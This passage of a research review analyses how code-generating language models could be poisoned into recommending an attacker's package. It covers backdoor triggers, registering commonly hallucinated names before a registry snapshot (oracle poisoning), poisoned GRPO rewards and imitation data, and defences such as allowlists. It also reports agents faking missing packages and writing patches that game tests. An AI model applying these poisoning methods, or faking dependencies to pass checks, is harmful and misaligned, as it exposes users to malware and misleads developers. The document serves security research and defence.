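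An attacker could also aim for a backdoor, in which the import appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A trigger would help the model distinguish poisoned tasks from clean ones, so penalties in the clean tasks would do less to weaken the behaviour. It would also reduce the number of victims, because only users whose requests contained the trigger would be exposed. A natural trigger, such as the name of a popular framework, would reach many more people than a secret phrase. *ImportSnare* and similar attacks need the attacker's text in the model's context each time, whereas a framework's name would be in the context whenever somebody used the framework. *Malice in Agentland* found that attackers could implant triggered behaviour in agents by poisoning training examples, the base model or the environment, but it studied agents that learn from recorded interactions, not tests that reward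 an import.

Finally, the package has to remain available. It must work in the sandbox during training, and users must be able to install it after the company releases the model, possibly months later. Malicious code may not last that long. Nolan reports that the malicious code in LiteLLM disappeared within hours of its discovery, though LiteLLM is so widely used that many people could have noticed it. The registry would have no reason to remove a harmless package during the wait, and the attacker could add malicious code in a later version.

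Even if the registry removed the package, the model would keep recommending it, just as models already recommend some malicious packages that registries have removed.

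## When the package registry decides what counts as correct

To tamper with tests, an attacker has to reach something the developer trusts, such as a vendor's files or an environment on a shared hub. The attacker doesn't need that access if the developer uses the package registry to decide which of the model's answers are right, since anyone can add a name to the registry. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen et al.) calls this attack oracle poisoning, where the oracle is whatever source labels an output as right or wrong. (*Oracle Poisoning* (2026) uses the term for the corruption of data that agents read while they work.) *LLM Ghostbusters* describes the attack as a weakness of its own method, Adaptive Unlearning, which is meant to stop models from inventing package names.

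### How Adaptive Unlearning works

Adaptive Unlearning retrains a finished model on its own answers. The labels come from a snapshot of PyPI's package names, which the researchers saved before the experiments and did not update.

1. The model writes code for each training prompt.
2. A program asks the model which packages the code requires, and which packages would be useful for the task.
3. The program looks up every name from the replies in the snapshot.
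4. It marks names in the snapshot for reinforcement and missing names for suppression. It marks all other text to stay as it is.
5. The model trains on the marked replies several times before the program collects new ones.
6. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of collection, the model rewords the prompt and the process repeats.

Training on each batch repeatedly and rewording the prompts both reduced the share of invented names. When the model trained on each batch only once, 13.8% of the names it gave were still invented, compared with 4.0% after 14 passes. The rate was 10.7% with no rewordings (another passage in the paper gives 12.7%) and 3.9% with six per prompt. It rose again at 20 passes and at ten rewordings.

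Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which here has three parts:

total loss = 1.00 × reinforcement + 1.25 × suppression + 1.00 × holding steady

Let p be the probability the model now gives a token, and p₀ the probability the original model gave it. Each part adds up one of these amounts over the tokens it covers:

reinforcement, for names in the snapshot: −log p

suppression, for missing names: log(1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β)

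holding steady, for everything else: −log p

The first and third amounts shrink as a token becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as it becomes less likely. The setting β controls the strength of suppression. If β is 1, the suppression loss starts at 0.69 and falls to about 0.10 once the token is a tenth as likely as it was. Making the token even less likely can then lower the loss only slightly, so the pressure to suppress it fades, which helps protect the rest of the model. The third amount also protects the model by including ordinary text in the loss. An early version of the method left that text out, and the model's coding ability fell severely.

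As written, the formula treats a name in the snapshot exactly like ordinary text, because it uses the same calculation and weight to reinforce the name as it does to hold the text steady. Real names gain probability mainly because the missing names around them lose it.

### What the experiments found

Spracklen and colleagues trained the models on 20 prompts chosen because they made the models invent many names, so the starting rates are higher than usual. They tested on 40 new prompts, which ChatGPT had produced by rewording each training prompt twice. The results therefore show that the training carries over to new wording, but not whether it carries over to new tasks.

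The two models were versions of DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The coding scores below are the percentages of short Python problems each model solved on its first attempt. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add stricter tests to the original benchmarks.

| | 7B before | 7B after | 16B before | 16B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented share of package names | 21.23% | 2.56% | 27.75% | 6.13% |
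| HumanEval | 66.5 | 73.2 | 81.1 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 62.2 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| MBPP | 74.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 81.2 |
| MBPP+ | 65.1 | 62.2 | 70.4 | 68.8 |
| Average coding score | 67.0 | 68.6 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

The smaller model almost stopped inventing package names and coded slightly better on average. The larger one reduced its invented names by less, and its average coding score fell by about four points. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the larger model did worse because only about 2.4 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, which scatters the training signal, but they did not test this.

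A much simpler method, training the model against invented names, cut the smaller model's rate to 7.2% with no change in its average coding score. The additional parts of Adaptive Unlearning account for the rest of the improvement. Without suppression, the rates stayed at 12.1% for the smaller model and 24.1% for the larger. Without reinforcement, they were 12.4% and 7.1%, so suppression accounted for nearly all of the larger model's improvement. The comparison is uneven for the smaller model, because the full method trained for longer than either partial version and at five times the learning rate.

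The paper also describes the effect as isolated to package names, but its measurements only partly support this. The researchers measured how far each model's output probabilities had moved from the original model's. For the smaller model, the shift was 1.42 on questions about packages and 0.08 on code, but 0.99 on general instructions.

### One name before and after registration

Suppose a prompt asks for a program that needs one package. The model names a real package in 30% of its replies, an invented package `<X>` in 40%, and various other invented packages in the remaining 30%. For simplicity, assume that training completely removes every name it suppresses and that the names that are left gain the freed probability in proportion to their starting shares.

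| Name in the reply | Share at the start | Label if `<X>` is unregistered | Share after training | Label if an attacker registered `<X>` before the snapshot | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real package | 30% | Reinforce | 100% | Reinforce | 43% |
| `<X>` | 40% | Suppress | 0% | Reinforce | 57% |
| Other invented names | 30% | Suppress | 0% | Suppress | 0% |

The model learns to give the real name every time when it is trained on a snapshot without the attacker's registration. If the snapshot includes that registration, the same training makes the model produce `<X>` more often than it did before the attempted fix, even though the attacker has not changed the prompts, the training program or any test.

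The developer would not notice the problem, because the same snapshot is used to label the training data and measure the result. The measured share of invented names falls to 0% in both cases. Once the lookup stops counting `<X>` as an error, the share even starts lower, at 30% instead of 70%.

Spracklen and colleagues present oracle poisoning as a limitation and did not test it. Their experiments do show how strongly the method can promote a name that passes the lookup. On one prompt about Python web frameworks, two invented names fell from high probability towards zero, while `uvicorn`, a popular web server, and `wsgiref` rose from near zero to near certainty. `wsgiref` comes with Python and needs no installation, yet the researchers' check counted it as a valid recommendation.

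If the attacker registers `<X>` after the developer has saved the snapshot, the label stays at "suppress". A developer who queried PyPI live would be exposed for longer, but registering the name late in training might achieve little, because the model would rarely write `<X>` by then and the method reinforces only names that the model produces.

As with tampered tests, the attack therefore works best with names that models already invent often. Because people had registered so few of the invented names, Churilov concludes that the precondition for oracle poisoning occurs but is rare. None of those registrations is known to have been part of an attempt to poison a training run. An attacker could register the most common names, but would have to guess which of them the developer's prompts would lead the model to invent.

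### Rewards for packages that exist or install

The same flaw should affect any reward for naming a package that exists or for installing one successfully. This is an inference from how such rewards work, and nobody has demonstrated the attack.

Suppose a developer using GRPO gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the package it names exists and 0 if it does not. Of eight attempts, three name a real package, two name `<X>` and three name other invented packages. While `<X>` is unregistered, the two attempts that name it each have an advantage of −0.77. Once the attacker registers it, five attempts pass instead of three, and the advantage of those two rises to +0.77, the same as for the attempts that name the real package.

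Stricter checks make the attacker do more work, but they don't verify who published the package. A package passes an install check if it installs without errors, and an import check if it contains a module with the expected name, which the publisher can choose freely. It could even pass tests of the program's behavior if the attacker copied working code from a genuine open-source library.

Developers have good reasons to use these signals. In *PIPer*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write scripts that install everything a software project needs. On a separate set of 420 projects, the number it could set up within five tries rose from 32 to 103. In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate 2,500 scripts by a larger model, chosen from those that had finished without an error code. A script that tried to install an unregistered package name could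 fail and be left out of such a collection, but the same script could be included if an attacker had registered the name.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. A script scored 0 if it failed, and otherwise 1 minus 0.01 for each import that remained unresolved. Running so many scripts in isolation is resource-intensive, so at this stage Kovrigin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict the results instead. Registering a name would not directly change a prediction, which makes this reward resistant to the attack, but GPT-4.1 might also treat a nonexistent package as real.

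Coding agents can sometimes access the public package registry during reinforcement learning. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents in training used pip to download a package's source code, which gave them the reference solution to their task. The developers treated this as cheating and restricted the agents to local information. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists verifiers that need network access among the faults that stop rewards from reflecting what the agent did, and recommends packaging everything the verifiers need in advance. That should also prevent a newly registered package from changing a reward, if the packaged software was sound at the start.

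A successful setup is weak evidence that a package is genuine, even when no attacker is involved. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on projects that each needed a package they had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a company's private server. In the first runs, the agents tried an ordinary install, and when that failed they wrote a fake package so that the tests would pass. The paper's two setup systems both recorded most of these runs as successes. In later runs of one system, agents faked the package in all 16 runs, and in 15 of 24 when the prompt forbade it. If an attacker had registered one of the missing names on PyPI, the ordinary install would probably have fetched the attacker's package.

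### What an audited snapshot would miss

Spracklen and colleagues' remedy is to take the labels from a registry snapshot audited for malicious registrations. They do not describe how to do the audit or say that they audited their own snapshot.

The registry's size is not the main obstacle. PyPI held about 857,000 names in July 2026, but the auditor would need to check only the ones the model produces in training. Scanners can also handle large volumes. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined 91,949 PyPI packages in 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious packages a day with two false alarms.

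A bigger problem is that an attacker may wait to add malware until a model has learned to recommend the package, so an earlier audit scan would correctly find none. The auditor would have to judge whether the package has a credible history and real users, and that requirement would also exclude some legitimate new projects.

Scanners also miss some malware already in the registry. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that GuardDog, an open-source scanner, caught 94% of the malicious packages in one test set but only 68% in a set of newer ones. The paper's own tool caught 99% and 94%. Of the 19 malicious packages the paper's tool missed in the first set, eight contained no malicious code themselves but imported a malicious dependency, and six installed code from elsewhere when they ran. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until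 November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Any snapshot of PyPI from that period would have listed it as a real package.

Auditing a package name also doesn't cover later releases. LiteLLM is a genuine package and deserves a "reinforce" label, but a malicious release of it was available for 2 hours and 32 minutes in 2026. In its incident report, PyPI (2026) estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetched whichever version was newest. When a model writes `pip install` followed by only a package name, users get the newest version, which may not be the one the auditor examined.

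Snapshots also go out of date. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, so by the end of that year a snapshot from its start would have labelled all of them as invented. Adaptive Unlearning would then train the model to avoid any of them that it named. The outdated lists that Churilov first used wrongly marked as missing 4.5% of the PyPI names and 12.6% of the npm names that were later rechecked. An old snapshot can also contain malicious packages that the registry has since removed. On npm, live lookups can be wrong too, because they count a placeholder that replaced malware as an existing package.

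A newer snapshot covers more genuine packages but leaves less time for people to discover bad ones. PyPI dealt with 92% of malware reports within 24 hours in 2025, so ignoring packages less than a few weeks old would avoid much of the malware that people report quickly. This delay would not stop an attacker who registered a harmless package and waited. *PackMonitor*, which prevents a model from writing any name outside a fixed list, also depends on the quality of its list.

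Developers could reduce the damage by leaving doubtful names unlabeled. In Adaptive Unlearning, this would mean excluding those names from the loss, since marking them to hold steady would have the same effect as reinforcing them. Developers could also test the finished model against a later list audited by someone else. If investigators had exposed `<X>` by then, every recommendation of it would count as an error.

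## What poisoned and faulty rewards have been shown to teach models

Tests sometimes reward wrong code even when nobody has tampered with them. Researchers have counted these mistakes and trained models on rewards containing them, and the models did not always learn what the faulty tests rewarded. Deliberate poisoning has worked more consistently, but no published experiment has used tests to reward a model for importing a chosen package.

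### Tests that accept wrong code

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often wrong code can pass tests by having language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the start of the official fix, then tried to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches that passed the tests and the official fix on a range of inputs, and counted a task as hackable if a patch behaved differently from the fix on any of them.

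Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. One patch checked which function had called it and skipped the fix only inside two of the tests. Many of the other patches differed from the official fix only on inputs not mentioned in the bug report. If we count only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%.

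Wrong fixes also get into training data. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from 5,016 recorded attempts, which its developers kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches and found that 19.4% gave a different result from the official fix on a case in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, such as output in a different order. A model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, and further reviews by models put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these judgments. One of the patches judged wrong identified the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a table.

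These patches show a weakness in choosing training examples by test results alone. The same filter would keep an attempt that imported a malicious package, as long as the tests passed. Rajan makes no claim about what the patches taught the model.

### A model that did not learn from weak tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested directly whether rewarding a model for passing weak tests makes it worse. Zhang used GRPO to train two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task, which caught many more errors. Zhang trained each copy for 400 steps, repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and fixed the main analysis in advance. Zhang then scored both copies on 292 new tasks, using the larger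 kind of test set.

Training on the weak tests did almost no measurable harm. The copy trained on the stronger tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74), and both copies improved on the original model. The experiment could have missed a gap of up to about 1.5 points, but a larger one is unlikely for a model of this size and a run of this length.

This null result is informative because the weak tests did reward bad code. Over the five runs, 2,821 rewarded attempts failed the stronger tests. Zhang classified all of them and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faults in the stronger tests. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the confirmed shares were 45.4% and 62.8%.

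Yet the model did not come to rely on these mistakes. About 15% of rewarded attempts failed the stronger tests both at the start of training and at the end, and a run twice as long showed no growth either. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing errors through and probably did not teach the model new ones.

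GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this, because a correct program and an incorrect one earn the same reward if both pass the tests. The same is true of programs with and without an import when the tests allow the import but don't require it. But in about 12% of the experiment's groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt failed the stronger tests, so all the positive reinforcement went to incorrect programs.

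Even those groups did not produce a general habit, perhaps because each mistake was specific to one task. A program that mishandles empty lists may pass one task's tests, but that mistake doesn't help on a task about dates. An attacker's import line would be the same in every poisoned task, so its effects could add up. Zhang's result is therefore evidence against the idea that models exploit every fault in their tests, but it provides little evidence about faults that repeatedly reward the same line of code.

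The one possible sign of harm appeared on 47 new tasks whose original tests were weak, where the copy trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse than the other copy. But a few tasks accounted for most of this difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other two models.

### When one word earns the reward

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied faults that are the same on every task. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, using faulty verifiers they had built and a training method closely related to GRPO. Because they had the right answers, they could compare the models' reward with their real accuracy.

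One verifier gave full reward to any response that contained a particular word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin their responses with it but still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Their accuracy rose, then levelled off below what normal training achieved. Once nearly every response contained the word, almost all of them earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from.

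When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models had started writing Python-like code and making up its output, rather than just adding the word to their usual solutions. In one example, the model answered −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637. A low error rate at the start did not prevent this kind of failure, because training can make a rare mistake common.

Other verifiers rejected some correct answers. One rejected those that used a common format for marking formulas. The models stopped using that format, continued to learn arithmetic, and ended with about the same accuracy as normally trained models. A more extreme version rejected every correct answer written in English. Egashira and colleagues conclude that consistent mistakes of this kind slow training but have little effect on final performance, much like random errors.

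These results match the two ways tests could reward an import. Tests that passed any program with the right import would be like the verifier that rewarded a word. They might make the model a worse programmer, which its developer would probably notice. Tests that required both a correct program and the import would be like the verifiers that rejected correct answers for their form. The results suggest a model could adapt to such tests while still learning its main task, as an attacker would want.

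The comparison is limited because the models could easily avoid one way of writing formulas by using others they already knew. To pass a test that requires an unfamiliar package, a model would have to write a name it might never produce by chance. The experiment with "python" also suggests that rewarding an import could teach a model other habits, such as calling functions that similar packages usually contain, even if the attacker's package lacks them.

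### Poisoned tasks with an honest verifier

In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the attacker could add tasks to the training data but could not change the verifier. The 200 poisoned tasks made up about 2% of the data. Each combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and the researchers arranged the prompt so that a model refusing the request would usually leave the problem unanswered too. A model that complied could solve the problem and earn the reward. Because the verifier checked only the final answer, its scores were correct even though the training encouraged harmful responses.

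The researchers tried this with five models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. In the coding experiments, the models initially gave harmful responses to 9–25% of requests that contained the trigger. After training on the poisoned data, they did so for 63–76%, compared with 11–26% after training on clean data alone. The results for mathematics and science were similar. On ordinary coding benchmarks, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of models trained only on clean data, so those scores would not have revealed the attack.

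Training on the 200 poisoned tasks alone produced harmful responses to 59–77% of the triggered requests, about the same as training on those tasks mixed with 10,000 clean coding tasks. The clean tasks contained no trigger, so training on them did not push the model to unlearn the behaviour. This fits the argument that clean tasks weaken a model's habit of importing a particular package only if the model tries the import in those tasks and loses reward for it.

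This experiment gives the clearest evidence, among those published on language models, that an attacker can use reward to teach a hidden behaviour. The model wrote the harmful responses itself, and training reinforced them because they led to reward. An attacker might do something similar with packages, without tampering with the tests, by writing tasks that are much easier to solve with a particular package.

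But harmful responses were easier to reinforce than an unfamiliar import would be. The models already gave such responses occasionally, and repeated sampling produced more of them. The researchers chose tasks on which other models' attempts had varied most between success and failure, so that the models being trained could learn from the differences. A package name that a model never wrote would provide no such differences. The prompts also contained worked examples of the desired pattern, and the behaviour appeared mainly when the trigger was present. The experiment therefore does not show that reward can create a habit that appears in response to ordinary requests.

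### Training on attempts that import an attacker's library

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reports the only reinforcement learning experiment in this group that involved imports. It studies decentralised GRPO, in which several participants each use a model to write attempts at the training tasks and share them as text. Every participant then scores all the attempts and trains its own model on them. The attacker was one of four participants, so it supplied a quarter of the attempts, but it could not change the tasks or how the others scored the attempts.

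In the coding experiment, the model had to solve math problems by writing short Python programs. It earned a reward of 1 if the program printed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker submitted correct programs that imported a library the attacker could own and used it for some of the arithmetic. The library provided addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, all of which Python can do without importing anything.

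The honest participants' models learned to use the library. Within 100 rounds of training, more than half of the programs they wrote counted as successful attacks, averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter model.

The import spread even though the reward did not depend on it, because it appeared in attempts that were more likely to be correct. Suppose a group of 12 attempts contains three from the attacker, all correct, and nine from honest participants, of which three are correct. Half the group passes, so each of the attacker's attempts has an advantage of 1, while the honest attempts average −0.33. Training then reinforces everything that distinguishes the attacker's programs, including the import. If the honest participants get eight of their nine attempts correct, the advantage of each of the attacker's attempts falls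 to 0.30. Blagoev and colleagues likewise found that the attack weakens as the honest models improve.

The success rate probably understates the danger from a malicious package. Blagoev and colleagues did not count programs that imported the library but never called it, or programs that tried to import a function the library did not contain. Both kinds of program would still have triggered malware that runs on import.

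The honest models earned noticeably less reward during the coding attack than in normal training, although the researchers could not say why. An honest participant could block the attack by rejecting any attempt that contained a token its own model did not rank among the 50 most likely at that point. This defence would not help against tampered tests, because the model itself would have written the import.

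In a related attack that taught models to insert a meaningless phrase, the researchers penalised departures from the original model at two strengths, 0.01 and 0.1. Neither gave much protection. Both are far weaker than the penalty of 5 that kept imports rare in Mroueh's idealised calculation, so the results do not contradict that calculation.

This experiment shows that a model can learn during GRPO to write a useless import without help. But it skips the hardest step in the attack through tampered tests, which is getting the model to write the first imports itself. Here the attacker supplied them, and kept supplying more throughout training. Most developers train only on their own model's attempts, and Blagoev and colleagues knew of no decentralised system that paid its participants. They also counted only programs that answered training problems, so the result does not show how often the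 models would import the library for other kinds of work.

### Package habits learned by imitation

Models can learn to import the wrong package much more directly if an attacker supplies examples for them to copy. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that altered 200 of the 20,000 examples in a code training set to make a model import a lookalike of a popular web-scraping package. None of the altered examples involved web scraping, yet the attack succeeded in 98% of trials when the model later wrote web-scraping code.

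This is strong evidence that a habit of importing a particular package can spread beyond the tasks that taught it, and that 1% of the data can be enough. But the lookalike's name was very close to the real one, so the model only had to slightly change something it already wrote. The model also copied the import from examples, so it did not first have to produce it on its own.

Models trained by imitation can also learn to write insecure code mainly when a trigger is present. In one experiment in *Poison with Style* (2026), a poisoned model wrote code with a particular kind of vulnerability for 90.9% of prompts that had the trigger formatting. It did so for 5.8% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 3.4% for the original model. A developer who tested only prompts without the trigger might easily overlook such a small difference.

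*Malice in Agentland* describes a less direct attack in which the attacker never touches the training set. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate recordings of a strong "teacher" model carrying out tasks. In this experiment, the attacker controlled a web page or tool that the teacher used, and placed instructions there that led it to leak private data. The recordings of those leaks became training examples for the smaller model.

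In a customer-service setting, 200 of 4,000 recordings (5%) contained a leak, and the trained model leaked data in every trial with the same instructions. In a web-browsing setting, 1,242 of 54,000 recordings (2.3%) contained a leak, and the attack succeeded in 91.7% of trials. The instructions also worked on models that had not been trained on the poisoned recordings, but much less often, with success rates of 17% and 41%.

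A small increase in the number of poisoned examples could greatly raise the attack's success rate. When the researchers placed poisoned examples directly in the customer-service data, 40 had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded in 47% of trials on a 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. There may be similar thresholds when a model learns from reward, but they can't be estimated from these results, which come from models trained to imitate examples.

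The type of trigger mattered too. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a trigger of ordinary descriptive text worked in 98.2% of trials, while an equally long string of random-looking codes worked in 8.4%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that ordinary-looking file paths could activate malicious behaviour in a command-line agent. These results make it more plausible that the name of a popular framework could trigger an import, although neither study tested package choice.

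### What later training leaves in place

In *Malice in Agentland*, reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not remove a habit learned from poisoned examples. The researchers trained a poisoned customer-service model further with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to about 45%, while the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Syros and colleagues found similar numbers for coding agents they had trained to run a harmful command in response to a trigger. Over a short period of GRPO, the attack's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% for the smaller agent and from 84.1% to 83.8% for the larger one. In both studies, the clean tasks lacked the trigger, so the agents had no occasion to perform the harmful action and lose reward for it.

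The results therefore apply most directly to an import that a model writes only in response to a rare trigger. Clean tasks could still weaken a model's habit of importing a package in all of its statistics programs, but probably only if the package was missing from the tasks' sandboxes.

Syros and colleagues needed far more poisoned data than the other researchers, adding 25 or 50 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. On unfamiliar software projects, the attack succeeded in 33–63% of trials at the lower poisoning rate and 84–95% at the higher one. Success on these projects also depended on training the agents to mention the trigger in their reasoning before they acted. Without that reasoning, success at the higher poisoning rate fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller agent and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one.

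Nobody knows whether a rewarded import would need similar reasoning. GRPO reinforces the reasoning in a successful attempt along with the code, so a model might learn to justify the package before importing it. Such justifications could make the attack more persuasive to users, but they would also give developers something to look for.

The agents did not always carry the habit over to new tools. The smaller one ran the harmful command in 97% of trials with Claude Code, which the researchers had used to prepare the training examples, but in only 37% with Codex, which requires commands in a different form. A habit of importing a particular package might transfer more easily, because an import line looks the same in any coding tool, but the researchers did not test this.

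### Simulators and supplied opponents

Some experiments with games and robots show that an attacker can influence what a model learns without access to the reward. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker control of the simulator in which an agent trained. When the agent saw a trigger and did not take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaced its next few actions with random ones. The agent then usually did badly, so the unaltered rewards taught it to take the chosen action. The behaviour carried over to a real wheeled robot, which drove into another robot when the researchers showed it the trigger.

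In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplied an opponent for the agent to train against. The opponent occasionally performed a trigger move, then deliberately played badly if the agent responded as the attacker wanted. With triggers in 3% of the training data, the attack's peak success rate was above 90%.

Both attacks make one choice lead to better scores without changing the scoring rule, and a tampered sandbox image could do the same for a package. These experiments support this general idea, but their agents chose from a limited set of moves and tried each one often, whereas a language model chooses from an enormous number of possible programs.

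### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which tests reward a model for importing a chosen package. Nor is there any public report of such tests in a real training set. The experiments on language models each cover part of the attack:

| Experiment | What the model learned | Who wrote the first examples | Did the reward depend on it? |
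|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | To use a particular word | The model | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | To give harmful responses after a trigger | The model, with prompting | Yes, through the design of the tasks |
| Blagoev and colleagues | To import and use an attacker's library | The attacker | No, but the import came with correct answers |
| *Thought-Transfer* | To import a lookalike package | The attacker | No, the model copied examples |
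| *Malice in Agentland* | To leak data after a trigger | The attacker or a misled teacher model | No, the model copied examples |
| Syros and colleagues | To run a harmful command after a trigger | The attacker | No, the model copied examples |

In both experiments about imports, the attacker wrote the first imports. In the two experiments where reward taught the behaviour, the models already did it or could easily do it. None of these experiments tested whether a model can come up with an import by itself, learn from the reward to repeat it, and then use it for people who have not asked for it.

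Reward can almost certainly affect how a model handles packages, since Kovrigin and colleagues used it to improve a model's installation scripts. But they rewarded the model for using any package that made the project work, not for choosing one publisher's package over equally good alternatives.

The experiment could use a harmless package on a private registry, so nobody outside the laboratory could install it. As in Zhang's study, researchers would train copies of one model with the same tasks, seeds and amount of computing, and change only the tests. The first copy's tests would require the package, the second's would give a small bonus for using it, and the third's would merely allow it. The third copy would show whether the import becomes more common even without a reward, either by chance or because the package is available.

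The researchers would also have to vary how likely the model was, before training, to write the package name. They could compare a name the model already tends to invent with one it almost never produces. If only the first became a habit, package hallucination would be an important part of the training attack. If both did, perhaps because the task text mentioned the package, an attacker would have little need for names that models invent.

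The choice of tasks could also affect the result. For some tasks, one package is the obvious choice. *ImportSnare* reports that DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn in all 100 completions of a machine-learning prompt, although the temperature was set to zero. A model might be more likely to choose an unfamiliar package on specialised tasks for which it has no strong favourite.

After training, the researchers would ask the model for programs without mentioning the package. Some requests should resemble the poisoned tasks and others should not. The researchers should count every import of the package, even if the program never uses it. If the model imported the package in 1% of its answers, 1,000 answers would contain about ten imports. At the rate of one in 7,700 for a commonly invented name, 1,000 answers would probably contain none. If no import appeared in 1,000 answers, the true rate would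 probably be below about 0.3%. Each version would need several training runs, because the result could depend on whether the model happened to write the import early in training.

The researchers could then train the model further on clean tasks and count the imports again. They should do this both with and without the package installed in the sandboxes, since the two cases could produce opposite results. They should also check whether the model's performance on ordinary coding tests has changed enough for a developer to notice.

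An experiment of this size seems affordable. Zhang found a clear answer with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 250 tasks, and Blagoev and colleagues took 100 rounds to teach a model of the same size to use a library. A positive result would show that the attack is possible, but not how well it would work on the much larger models that most people use. A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the model never wrote the import during training, it could not have been rewarded for it, and a different name or prompt might still work. If the model wrote the import, earned the reward and still did not use the package for ordinary requests, that would be much stronger evidence against the attack.

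## Stopping wrong package names before installation

A malicious package does no harm until it is installed, whether the model invented its name or learned it from tampered tests. First, the model has to write the name, a person or agent has to accept it, the installer has to request the package, and the registry has to supply it. Developers, users and registries can each block the name at one of these points, but many defences work only while the name is unregistered.

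### Better information and better habits

Spracklen and colleagues tested three ways to make a model invent fewer package names. One was retrieval, which gave the model some real names before it answered. They had a Llama 2 model write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help with, which produced 65,000 statements linking a package to a topic. They then added to each prompt the five statements closest to it in meaning.

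In self-checking, the model judged whether its own package names were valid and tried again, up to five times, if it rejected any. In fine-tuning, the researchers retrained the model on its earlier answers after removing the invented names.

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, invented names | CodeLlama 7B, invented names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
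| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. *PackMonitor* reports a much larger drop for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. It also reports that the fine-tuned models often failed to follow formatting instructions. Spracklen and colleagues counted a name as invented if it was missing from a package list, so any name an attacker had already registered would have stayed in the training data.

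Retrieval was less effective in later tests. *PackMonitor* reports that, on tasks designed to provoke invented names, retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names from 8.4% to 5.8% but left Qwen2.5-Coder's at about 3.3%. In Rust, Zheng and colleagues showed three models the five most relevant crates for each task. Two models improved by one or two percentage points, and the third got slightly worse. Self-checking improved results slightly more, by 2.2 to 3.3 points.

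Both methods also slow down answers, which took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long with retrieval and up to 1.9 times as long with self-checking in the *PackMonitor* tests. Retrieval also gives attackers another target. *ImportSnare* steered models towards chosen packages through the documents the models retrieved. Limiting the database to popular packages makes this attack harder, but it leaves out the obscure packages whose names models are most likely to get wrong.

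### Allowing only listed names

A registry contains a finite number of names, so a program with a list of them can stop a model from writing any others. *PackMonitor* does this by following the model's output as it is written. Once `pip install` appears in a code block, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a listed name and sets the probability of every other token to zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry in the list.

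Suppose `scikit-learn` and `scikit-image` are the only names on the list that begin with `scikit-`. After writing `scikit-`, the model gives a 60% probability to an ending that no package has, 30% to `learn` and 10% to `image`. Removing the nonexistent ending raises `learn` to 75% and `image` to 25%. But if an attacker registers the invented name and the developer then updates the list, the invented ending returns to 60%.

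The researchers used a list of 706,618 PyPI names and tested five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of invented names fell to zero for all five, as the method guarantees. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. Preparing a list of that size takes about 4.4 seconds, so the program does it once and saves the result, which then loads in less than a tenth of a second.

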